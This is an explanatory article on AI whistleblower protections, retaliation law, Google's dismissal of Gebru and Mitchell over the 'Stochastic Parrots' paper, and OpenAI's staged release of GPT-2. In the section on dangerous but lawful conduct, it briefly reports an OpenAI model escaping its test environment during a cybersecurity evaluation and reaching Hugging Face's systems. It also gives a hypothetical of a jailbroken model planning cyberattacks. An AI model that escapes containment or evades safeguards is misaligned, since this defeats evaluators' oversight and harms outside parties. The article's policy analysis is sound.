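# Whistleblowers and early critics of large language models: how AI developers have received criticism

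## What whistleblowing means at an AI company, and how an employer can respond

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can write and answer questions, and recent versions can also act through software tools, for instance by running code or browsing the web. A few companies build the most capable models. Since 2019, researchers, employees, directors and outside groups have warned that some of these companies were building or releasing LLMs without enough care. Several of the people who gave these warnings have since left their jobs, some against their will.

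Employees usually see a model's risks first, because they run the early tests, read the results and hear the arguments about the launch date before the model is released. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that often only the people who helped create a model have the information and expertise to identify its dangers. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that the companies held a great deal of non-public information about their systems, with weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Evidence from other industries offers some support. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite the legal scholar Sonia Katyal as saying that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. But fraud has a legal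 definition, and it is harder to establish whether a model is too dangerous to release. An employee who sees one team's results may also lack information that the rest of the company has.

### Roles and channels

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses conduct they believe is unlawful or dangerous to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A dissenting employee argues against a decision within the company, without disclosing anything the others in the discussion don't already know. An outside critic publicly disputes what a developer does or claims, usually based on published papers, the released product or public records. The company can't fire an outside critic, but it can still take legal action against them.

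Within a year, one researcher can pass through all these roles by objecting to a launch in a team meeting, taking the test results to the board, resigning, and then writing about the company from outside. The step from dissent to disclosure matters a great deal legally, and safety staff can have trouble showing that they took it. Lawyers call this the problem of "duty speech", meaning speech that is part of the speaker's job. A red-teamer, whose job is to attack a model to find its weaknesses, routinely writes up dangers. Ganz and Koch point out that a company that punishes a red-teamer over one of these write-ups can argue that the employee was merely doing their job and was not whistleblowing.

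US courts disagree about a similar argument in discrimination law. Some have held that a compliance officer who only processes complaints gets no protection until they "step outside" that role. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) rejects this rule because it discourages the officials most likely to discover violations from speaking up.

A concern normally goes first to the employee's manager, who may be able to fix the problem quickly but may also be responsible for the deadline that caused it. It then goes to an internal committee, a reporting line or the board of directors. Microsoft, for example, tells staff that they can report concerns about its safety framework through its existing channels, "with protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that promise and gives the company 75%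 for its speak-up culture, but the score is based on Microsoft's written statements, not on what happened to employees who used the channels. Boards are at a disadvantage in handling concerns because they know less than the managers they oversee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes an audit team that could report suspected misconduct directly to the board.

The next channel after the board is a regulator or another public authority. In September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, invited workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Such an office needs staff who can understand a technical complaint, and Ganz and Koch consider a lack of such staff a threat to the whole arrangement.

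An employee can go further outside the company by talking to a journalist, who can check the claim and withhold the employee's name. But the employee has often broken a confidentiality agreement by talking, and US law offers little protection. International best practice is to protect public disclosure when the danger is urgent or grave, though Ganz and Koch call such protection unprecedented in the United States and do not recommend it there. The last option is a public post on a blog or social media, which no editor has checked and which usually carries the writer's name.

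The signatories of the 2024 letter accepted roughly this order. They agreed that concerns should first go through an anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert body, if an adequate one exists, and they claimed the freedom to go public if none does.

Whistleblowers in other fields have also tended to move outward. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. The sample is small and leans towards famous cases. It would not include a complaint that a manager quietly resolved, so the figures probably overstate how often people end up going outside. At least 87%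 of the whistleblowers appeared to act partly on moral grounds and at least a third appeared to hold a grudge, but neither motive shows whether a given warning was correct.

### What the employer can do

An employer has about seven possible responses, and it can use several at once:

- Accept the criticism and change the product, the release plan or the policy.
- Rebut it in public, by disputing the facts, the reasoning or the critic's account of events.
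- Restrict publication, for example by holding back a paper in publication review, the company's internal approval process for research by its staff.
- Invoke confidentiality, by reminding the person of a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids sharing confidential information, or a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the company even with public facts.
- Withhold equity, including vested equity, the shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned by time served, as OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to do until 2024.
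- Dismiss the person.
- Sue, or serve a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify, which can also reach critics who never worked for the company.

Retaliation means penalising a person because they raised a concern, so not everything on the list is retaliation. Some warnings are wrong, and a developer can answer one in public without penalising the person who raised it. Confidentiality also has a legitimate use. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection, accept that too broad a law might let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets to a competitor. They also observe that the threat of a lawsuit over a non-disclosure agreement can keep a person silent even if the suit would probably fail.

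The way AI companies pay and recruit gives such threats more force. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Many people in the industry also work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. Dismissal puts their right to stay at risk, which makes it harder to pursue a claim. Some employees stay silent without being threatened. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that staff may censor themselves because everyone at the company benefits from a release or a rise in its value, or because they worry about breaching a contract. There can also be a chilling effect, in which people who have not been punished stay silent because they have seen others punished, or believe they have.

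In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly. The ranges reflect gaps in the record. Disclosure harmed the whistleblower's career in about half of the cases and had little or no effect on it in 23–40%. None of the 30 whistleblowers worked at an AI developer, and famous cases may well be the ones that went badly, so the figures are a poor estimate of what would happen to an AI employee, though they roughly indicate what one might fear.

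### Dangerous but lawful

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people, generally employees, who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing. It notes that American protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones. Private companies, however, build most of the large models. Most of the laws that do cover their employees protect only reports of illegality, and much of what AI staff have warned about was legal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes California's general statute as the most important existing protection for staff at the leading developers, but the statute doesn't cover reports of serious public safety risks that involve no legal violation.

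In an example from Bullock and Arnold, a company trains a model that outperforms its rivals. A routine safety test then shows that, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round a model's safeguards), the model can plan and execute cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, otherwise ignores the danger, and misrepresents the test results in public. It is highly uncertain whether the company has done anything illegal before a disaster occurs, though an enterprising prosecutor might find a charge that fits afterwards. An employee who confidentially reported the results to a government agency before a disaster might therefore have no remedy if the company fired them.

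That was a hypothetical in June 2025. A year later, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) described a real event in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. An OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told a government body.

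Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, thinks the gap in legal protection is narrower. He told TechTarget that about 45 states recognise a "public policy" exception to the employer's freedom to dismiss, and that it should cover an employee who develops AI and has a valid concern about a catastrophe, without requiring proof that anyone broke a law. He may be right about some courts, but the National Conference of State Legislatures says the exception varies a good deal between states, and that most accept only public policy already expressed in a constitution or statute. In those states, a warning about a danger that no legislature has addressed would be unlikely to qualify.

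The usual proposal for closing the gap is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, a standard that already covers federal employees. A bill to extend it to AI workers was still pending in autumn 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Because the danger must be "specific", Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would probably not cover reports about highly speculative future harms, and some of the gravest fears about AI concern such harms. LawAI considers protecting only reports that a company has broken its own safety policy a poor substitute, because it would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

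### At-will employment and the test for retaliation

Every US state except Montana presumes that employment is at-will, meaning an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for no reason or for any reason that isn't illegal. Retaliation for legally protected activity is one illegal reason. A contract can change the at-will default, but NCSL notes that American companies typically negotiate individual agreements only with high-level employees.

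If an employee at an AI company warned of a danger that broke no law, and no statute or exception covered the warning, the company could in principle dismiss them for it, say so openly, and face no liability. That would still be retaliation in the ordinary sense. A failed lawsuit may therefore show only that the law did not cover the report, and does not establish why the person lost the job.

Companies rarely announce such a motive, so others have to infer it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates complaints under a range of federal whistleblower laws, asks its investigators to establish four things: the worker did something the law protects, the employer knew or suspected it, the employer then took an action that could discourage a reasonable employee from doing what the worker did, and the protected act helped cause that action. The last is usually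 the hardest to establish. Five questions, largely in line with OSHA's guidance on evidence, help test for it.

A short gap between the warning and the penalty supports a claim of retaliation, especially if nothing happened in between that would justify the penalty by itself. Ganz and Koch propose that the law presume retaliation for any penalty within 90 days of the warning, following a Californian model. Timing alone is weak evidence, though, particularly in cases involving safety researchers, because someone who raises concerns every month will always have raised one recently.

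If an employer's stated reason for acting against an employee changes or turns out to be false, that suggests it is a pretext that hides the real reason. OSHA cautions that a false reason is not always a pretext, because the employer may have sincerely but mistakenly believed that the employee had misbehaved.

If an employer gives its reason for disciplining or dismissing an employee in a dated letter at the time, others can compare later explanations with it. Written disciplinary rules also help, because others can check whether the company followed its own procedure.

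One test of a company's stated reason for a dismissal is how it treated other employees who did the same thing. If ten engineers sent files to their personal accounts and the company dismissed only the one who had complained about a launch, its rule against sending files does not explain the dismissal.

Finally, is there evidence beyond the two parties' own accounts, such as internal documents, colleagues' testimony, or the findings of a court or regulator? An OSHA investigator can interview witnesses and collect records, but a newspaper reader often has only a company statement and a former employee's post, which seldom show more than that retaliation is possible.

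Proof that an employee broke a rule does not settle whether the employer retaliated, because the employer may have acted for both reasons. Suppose that an engineer complains to the board about a launch and, two weeks later, breaks company policy by sending a confidential test report to a friend at a university. Management may still have dismissed the engineer because of the complaint, when it would otherwise have given only a warning. According to OSHA's manual, a retaliation complaint can succeed under many of the laws the agency enforces even if the employer's "reason, while true, is only one of the reasons for its conduct".

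Statutes differ in how much the motive must have mattered. Under the strictest standard, "but-for" causation, the engineer has to show that the company would not have dismissed them without the complaint, although the complaint need not be the only cause. Under the "contributing factor" standard, which Ganz and Koch prefer, the engineer only has to show that the complaint affected the decision in some way. The company can then avoid liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The engineer probably loses under both standards if the company has always dismissed people who leak test reports, and has a good case under both if it has only ever issued warnings. The choice of standard matters most when nobody has leaked a report before. There is then no earlier case to compare, which hurts the engineer under the but-for standard and the company under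 the contributing-factor standard.

An employer can legitimately dismiss someone who has made a protected complaint if it does so for a different reason. The EEOC cites the case of a head of human resources at an Ohio state agency who told her employer's lawyer that the agency was mishandling discrimination matters. The court held that the law protected her report, but found that the agency had dismissed her for her own mismanagement.

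## Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, 2020 to 2021

From 2018 to 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen researchers who studied the social harms of the company's technology. In November 2020 Google ordered Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of LLMs or take her name off it, and within three months both women had left the company. Google says that Gebru resigned, but she says that Google fired her. Google says that it dismissed Mitchell for moving confidential files.

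The paper was about a technology important to Google's business. Google researchers had invented the Transformer, the design behind most LLMs, in 2017, and Google's language model BERT helped power its search engine, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*.

### What the paper argued

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reviewed existing studies and included no new experiments. Emily Bender is a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, and Angelina McMillan-Major was a graduate student there. Mitchell was listed as the fourth author under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to the acknowledgments, the paper had seven authors, and their employer ordered some of them to remove their names. In lecture slides also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*,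 Bender (2021) later named the other three as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

"Stochastic Parrots" first discusses the energy and money that language models require. It cites a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and two colleagues that one automated search for a better language model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Strubell's team also estimated that a gain of 0.1 points in BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, could cost $150,000 in computing. Bender and her co-authors objected that large English models mostly served people who were already well off, while climate change threatened places such as the Maldives, and nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

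The longest part of "Stochastic Parrots" argues that each step of collecting training data from the web narrows the range of people represented, though developers tended to assume that a big enough sample would represent everyone. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, its 2019 model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. A survey had found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to pick out web pages that resembled the GPT-2 set, and nobody measured what else the filter removed. Another widely used collection dropped every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them about sex, which would also have reduced the amount of text from LGBTQ communities.

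Models pick up the associations in such data. BERT, for example, linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words. "Stochastic Parrots" expressed doubt that audits could catch all such problems, because auditors have to know in advance which groups to check, and software that scores text for toxicity is itself biased against some groups. The paper also warned of "documentation debt", in which a developer gathers a data set without documenting it and later finds it too large to document.

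"Stochastic Parrots" also argued that the pursuit of scale took researchers' time away from systems that might capture meaning and from smaller, well-documented data sets in more languages. Researchers were putting great effort into raising scores on tests of language understanding, but other studies had shown that models passed some of these tests by exploiting accidental cues in the questions.

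The title refers to the paper's claim that language models produce text without reference to its meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by probability, and the paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in the training data. People who read fluent text assume that somebody meant it, so they may trust it even when nobody vouches for it. In one of the paper's examples, which predates LLMs, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The paper also cites an experiment in which GPT-3 wrote as a conspiracy theorist, producing text that extremists could use to fill recruitment forums. In another experiment it cites, researchers extracted personal information that a model had seen in its training data, which was easier with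 larger models.

"Stochastic Parrots" proposed fairly modest remedies. It recommended that researchers report energy use, set aside part of each budget for documentation and collect only as much data as they could document. It also recommended that they hold a "pre-mortem" before building a model, in which a team imagines that the project has failed and works out why. The paper raised the possibility that developers could watermark synthetic text so that others could detect it. It urged the field to consider other directions but didn't call for a ban on large models.

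### From approval to exit

Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, about the draft in October 2020. He replied that it was not his area of expertise but he would learn from reading it, according to a passage from *Wired* quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*. The paper passed Google's publication review and went to FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* dates the submission to October 2020.

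*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) is the fullest account of what followed. Simonite apparently relied mainly on the two researchers' side of the story, though Gebru had made notes at the time.

About a week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, the executive above Gebru's manager, called her to a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper, or to remove her own name and those of several team members, by 27 November. She was vague about the objections. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, then received a document listing criticisms of the paper, with instructions to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. He read it to her on 26 November. As Gebru recalls, it contained no specific edits, but there were complaints that the paper treated topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and a claim that Google had engineered all its own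 uses of LLMs to avoid the problems described. Gebru replied with six pages the next day and asked how she might revise the paper. On 30 November Kacholia asked her to confirm that the authors would withdraw the paper or take Google's name off it.

Gebru sent two emails on 1 December. In the first, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later papers. Otherwise she would leave, once she had time to make sure her departure would not destabilise her team. The second went to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's AI laboratory, and was printed in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. In it she described the order to retract the paper, accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices", and told colleagues to stop writing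 documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for acting on them. She suggested they look for ways to put pressure on the company from outside.

On 2 December, while Gebru was on holiday, Kacholia refused the conditions and wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed in her email. Kacholia also called parts of the message to the mailing list "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her.

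Colleagues and outside researchers published a letter of protest. Kahn (2020) reported in *Fortune* that more than 1,400 people had signed it by the morning of 4 December, nearly 600 of them Google employees. MIT Technology Review gave a higher, presumably later, count of more than 1,400 Google staff and 1,900 others. On 9 December Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised staff an inquiry. In his memo, quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, he accepted responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily". Gebru objected that he had apologised for the effect of her departure and not for what the company had done.

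The conference accepted the paper on about 11 December, after its own peer review. Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. The authors presented the paper in March.

### The two accounts

Dean gave Google's version in an email to staff on 3 December. He wrote that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that somebody had approved and submitted it without waiting for their comments. A team from several departments then judged that it fell below Google's standard. He said the paper discussed the environmental cost of large models but ignored later research on efficiency, and raised concerns about bias without covering recent work on reducing it. Gebru had set conditions, including that Google name everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and had said that if they were not met she would leave and work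 out an end date. Google accepted what Dean called her decision to resign.

Gebru replied, "I hadn't resigned," in a post quoted by Fabiani (2020) in *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google*. She said she had asked to discuss a last date after her holiday. Both sides therefore agree that she conditionally offered to leave at some later time, and nobody disputes that Google chose the date. They disagree about whether her offer amounted to a resignation.

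Gebru's supporters said Google was enforcing review rules it normally ignored. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Members of Gebru's team said reviewers routinely approved papers at very short notice.

Dean's criticism of the contents was partly fair. The draft obtained by MIT Technology Review had 128 references and did mention several efforts to shrink models and cut their cost. The published version, with 158 references, covers efficiency reasonably well but has little on methods for reducing bias in a trained model, which was Dean's other complaint. A reviewer would normally handle a gap like that by asking for a paragraph and some citations, and Gebru had asked for guidance on revising.

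Google told *Wired* that managers had not explained their feedback more openly partly because they feared Gebru would share it across the company. A Language Log post called the paper "bland and uncontroversial" and said that, at best, Google had harmed itself in the dispute. One commenter on the post argued that reviewers had good reason to worry about accusations of racism and sexism, and that journalists had shown their side too little sympathy.

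### Google's review of "sensitive" papers

Three weeks after Gebru's exit, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) used internal communications and interviews with researchers to show that Google had tightened its control of research earlier that year. Under a new "sensitive topics" procedure, authors had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up subjects such as facial analysis or categories of race, gender and political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

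*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a reprint in Insurance Journal, lists more of the topics, including the oil industry, China, insurance, religion, self-driving vehicles and any study of bias in Google's own services. A senior manager told the researchers who wrote one paper on content recommendation to take care to "strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. Three current employees told Dave and Dastin, the Reuters reporters, that the policy had begun in June. Google declined to comment.

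Some checking of this kind is ordinary, since a company may reasonably want to know whether a paper reveals a trade secret or creates a legal problem. Asking for a more favourable tone is harder to defend as quality control, because readers of a Google paper about Google's technology cannot tell that a manager softened it. Given the June date, Google had not invented the extra scrutiny to stop Gebru.

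### Was it retaliation?

The law probably gave the paper little protection, because it described the risks of a lawful technology. Timnit Gebru's email had a stronger claim to protection, at least in principle, because US employment law protects many complaints of discrimination. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on her departure or Margaret Mitchell's.

The timing supports Gebru's account. Google ended her employment a day after her two emails, and nothing else of note happened in between. In Google's letter, Kacholia also cited her message to the mailing list when explaining why the departure should come sooner. Dean's account the next day emphasised resignation instead. The two explanations are compatible, because a company can treat a conditional offer to resign as a resignation and then bring the date forward for another reason. But by Google's own account, the message affected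 at least the date of her departure.

Google could answer that it objected to a manager telling hundreds of colleagues to stop work on diversity programmes, not to her complaint about discrimination or to the paper. Gebru's email contained both the call to stop work and the complaint, so Google's motive is hard to determine. In the cases of other staff that Reuters described, managers wanted changes of tone, whereas Gebru's managers ordered her to withdraw a paper that had already passed review, without offering edits. That suggests she was treated unusually, but three cases are a small sample and Google has not released its records. The evidence supports her claim that Google ended her employment before she had agreed to leave, but doesn't establish whether the reason was the paper, the complaint, her conditions or the way she wrote to colleagues.

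According to Simonite's sources inside Google, Mitchell had written a script to search her corporate email for notes she had kept on allegedly discriminatory incidents. She believed that racism and sexism had contributed to Gebru's exit. On 20 January Google suspended Mitchell, saying that she had triggered an internal security system. It dismissed her a month later, citing several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential, business-sensitive documents.

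That reason stayed the same from suspension to dismissal, and nobody seems to deny that she ran the script, but it could be only part of the explanation. Mitchell was a co-author of the disputed paper and was collecting evidence of discrimination, and Google dismissed her 79 days after Gebru's exit. Under the 90-day presumption that Ganz and Koch propose, Google might have had to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The most useful evidence would be how Google had treated other employees who copied files from their work accounts, but that is not public. Retaliation is possible, but the argument for it is weaker than in Gebru's case.

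### The energy figures

Strubell's estimate of 284 tonnes turned out to be far too high. The estimate was for a neural architecture search, an automated process that tries many model designs and keeps the best. Google researchers had run the search in 2018 to find a design called the Evolved Transformer, and Strubell's team estimated the emissions from the published description. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper repeated the estimate and wrongly said that Strubell's team had trained the model themselves.

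In April 2021 a group of mostly Google researchers, including Dean, used the company's own records to correct the estimate. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reported that the search had used 200 Google chips for 6.8 days and emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimate. Google's researchers had tested candidate designs on small "proxy" tasks and built only the winners at full size, but Strubell's team had assumed full-size tasks throughout. This misunderstanding caused most of the error, making the estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. The remaining factor of roughly 4.7 came from Google's more efficient chips and data centres.

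Some newspapers had made matters worse by reporting the search's emissions as those of training a single model. A developer can run a search once and reuse the result. When Google trained a chatbot called Meena with the new design, it avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had produced.

The correction is serious, but "Stochastic Parrots" came out a month before it and could not have cited it. Google had the records all along. Patterson and colleagues accept that outsiders could easily miss the proxy tasks. They recommend that developers measure and publish their own energy use so that nobody has to guess, and "Stochastic Parrots" had also called for this.

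They calculate the emissions of a training run in two steps:

- Energy in kilowatt-hours = hours of training × number of processors × average watts per processor × data-centre overhead ÷ 1,000.
- Emissions in tonnes = kilowatt-hours × kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour ÷ 1,000.

The calculation for GPT-3 used 10,000 processors running at 330 watts for 14.8 days, with an overhead of 1.10, which gives about 1,287 megawatt-hours. At the average carbon intensity of American electricity, 0.429 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 552 tonnes, about three times the emissions of a full passenger jet flying from San Francisco to New York and back. The paper's best-known example was wrong by a wide margin, but GPT-3, which already existed, had emitted nearly twice Strubell's mistaken figure for the search.

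A model's size is a poor guide to its emissions, however. GShard, a Google translation model, has more than 600 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) but uses only a small fraction of them for each word. Training it emitted 4.3 tonnes, under 1% of GPT-3's total, although GPT-3 has only 175 billion parameters. Patterson and colleagues conclude that the choice of model, chip and data centre can change the carbon footprint by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

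A later paper, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), calculated that good practice had cut the emissions of training a model of the original Transformer's quality 65-fold within two years. The prediction in its title doesn't follow from that alone, because developers can use the savings to train larger models. In its 2024 environmental report, Google said its 2023 emissions were 48% above their 2019 level and named data-centre electricity as a main cause. That total covers far more than training, so it can't refute the prediction, but it gives little sign that Google's overall footprint is shrinking. Training may also be the smaller part of machine learning's footprint. The 2022 paper cites an NVIDIA estimate that 80–90% of machine-learning work consists of running finished models, and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper had also warned that running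 models could use more energy than training them.

### Bias, documentation and understanding

Later research supports the paper's warning about bias. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked them to judge the speakers. The models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to low-prestige jobs and, in hypothetical trials, to convict them or sentence them to death. Training on human feedback had made the models' explicit statements about Black people more favourable without removing this bias.

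Developers have not adopted the proposal to collect only as much data as they can document. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual academic scorecard, found that companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though that year's index used some different criteria and included new companies.

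Gebru's assessment is more sweeping. She now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which states on its page for *Stochastic Parrots Day*, a 2023 event with the paper's listed authors, that many of the predicted harms have occurred. DAIR mentions exploited workers who filter hateful content and an engineer's claim that chatbots are sentient, a reference to Google's LaMDA. The engineer's claim illustrates the paper's point about readers who see a mind behind fluent text. But DAIR is hardly neutral, and poor conditions for content workers were not among the paper's main warnings.

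Researchers still disagree about whether LLMs understand anything. Bender and her co-authors argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because it has access to the form of language but not to the things or intentions behind it. Critics reply that predicting text well may require a model to build some internal representation of what the text describes. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal activity of a model made by Anthropic, their employer, while it wrote rhyming verse. The model activated candidate rhyme words before it began a line, and when the researchers suppressed one of them, it ended the line differently. This result is hard to reconcile with the "Stochastic Parrots" paper's claim that language models stitch words together "haphazardly".

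Other results favour the sceptics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model of the same general type on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they adapted it to predict the forces between the bodies, they found it had not learned anything like Newton's law. The model was small and specialised, so the result shows that a model can predict well without learning the underlying principle, but not that this always happens in the largest LLMs.

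Part of the disagreement is about what "meaning" requires. If it requires an intention to communicate with another person, no discovery about rhyme planning will settle the question. Current models do seem to have some meaning if all it takes is internal structure that corresponds to the subject and guides the output. Many of them also learn from images and human ratings, so the argument about learning from text alone applies less well to them than it did to GPT-3. The paper's practical warnings mostly hold either way, because a fluent false statement can mislead a reader whether or not the system that produced it understands anything.

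### Afterwards at Google and outside it

Google never published the findings of the inquiry that Pichai had promised. On the day Google dismissed Mitchell, Dean told staff that the company would streamline its publication process, adopt new procedures for sensitive departures and tie senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals, *Axios* reported. These changes addressed complaints about how Google had acted, but its managers still controlled what its researchers could publish.

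Bengio, who had managed both women, resigned in April 2021. Mitchell joined Hugging Face later that year. Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her exit, with about $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. There she could continue the same kind of research without a technology company's approval, but she lost the access to products she had at Google. Her team there had once persuaded engineers to stop Gmail's suggested replies from using "he" for an engineer by default.

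Neither woman's career ended, but both were already well known. Bender worried about a chilling effect on researchers with less standing, since many leading specialists in AI ethics worked for large technology companies. Bender herself had tenure and could give the draft to MIT Technology Review and speak under her own name. She asked the magazine not to name her co-authors who still worked at Google.

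## Early model releases and their critics, 2019 to 2023

Critics accused OpenAI of describing its own model too negatively. Nearly two years later, Google's managers made a similar complaint about the description of LLMs in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

### GPT-2: a developer warns about its own model

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways people might misuse such a model, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. The company therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2 but held back the full model, its training code and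 its data. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, the last on 5 November (Synced, 2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the month and size of each release.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and sampling code |
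| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | Six-month report and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a stronger detector |

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and NVIDIA, accused it on Twitter of spreading fear and obstructing other scientists' efforts to reproduce its results. EFF, a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had also released a model in stages. He praised the intention but told MIT Technology Review that he doubted "all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI had a financial reason to want attention. It set up a profit-making arm in March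 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July.

The company also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was setting one.

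By November OpenAI had nine months of evidence from monitoring public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, most of whom showed little technical understanding, but no sign that anyone was writing code for it. The researchers warned that this kind of monitoring would probably miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

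Experiments by outside partners gave more cause for concern. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models produced propaganda for each ideology. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to rate the credibility of synthetic news stories. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI said the small gap between the two largest models made it more willing to release the full one, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public.

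OpenAI's best detector identified the full model's text about 95% of the time, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. If one article in a hundred were synthetic and a detector were right about 95% of both synthetic and human articles, then among 10,000 articles it would correctly flag 95 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 human ones. About five in six of its flags would be wrong. In its August follow-up, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

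The critics seem to have been right about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had reproduced the model, and one of them, which included students at Brown University, published a similar model before OpenAI released its own. Even then, OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, though the delay may have helped prevent it.

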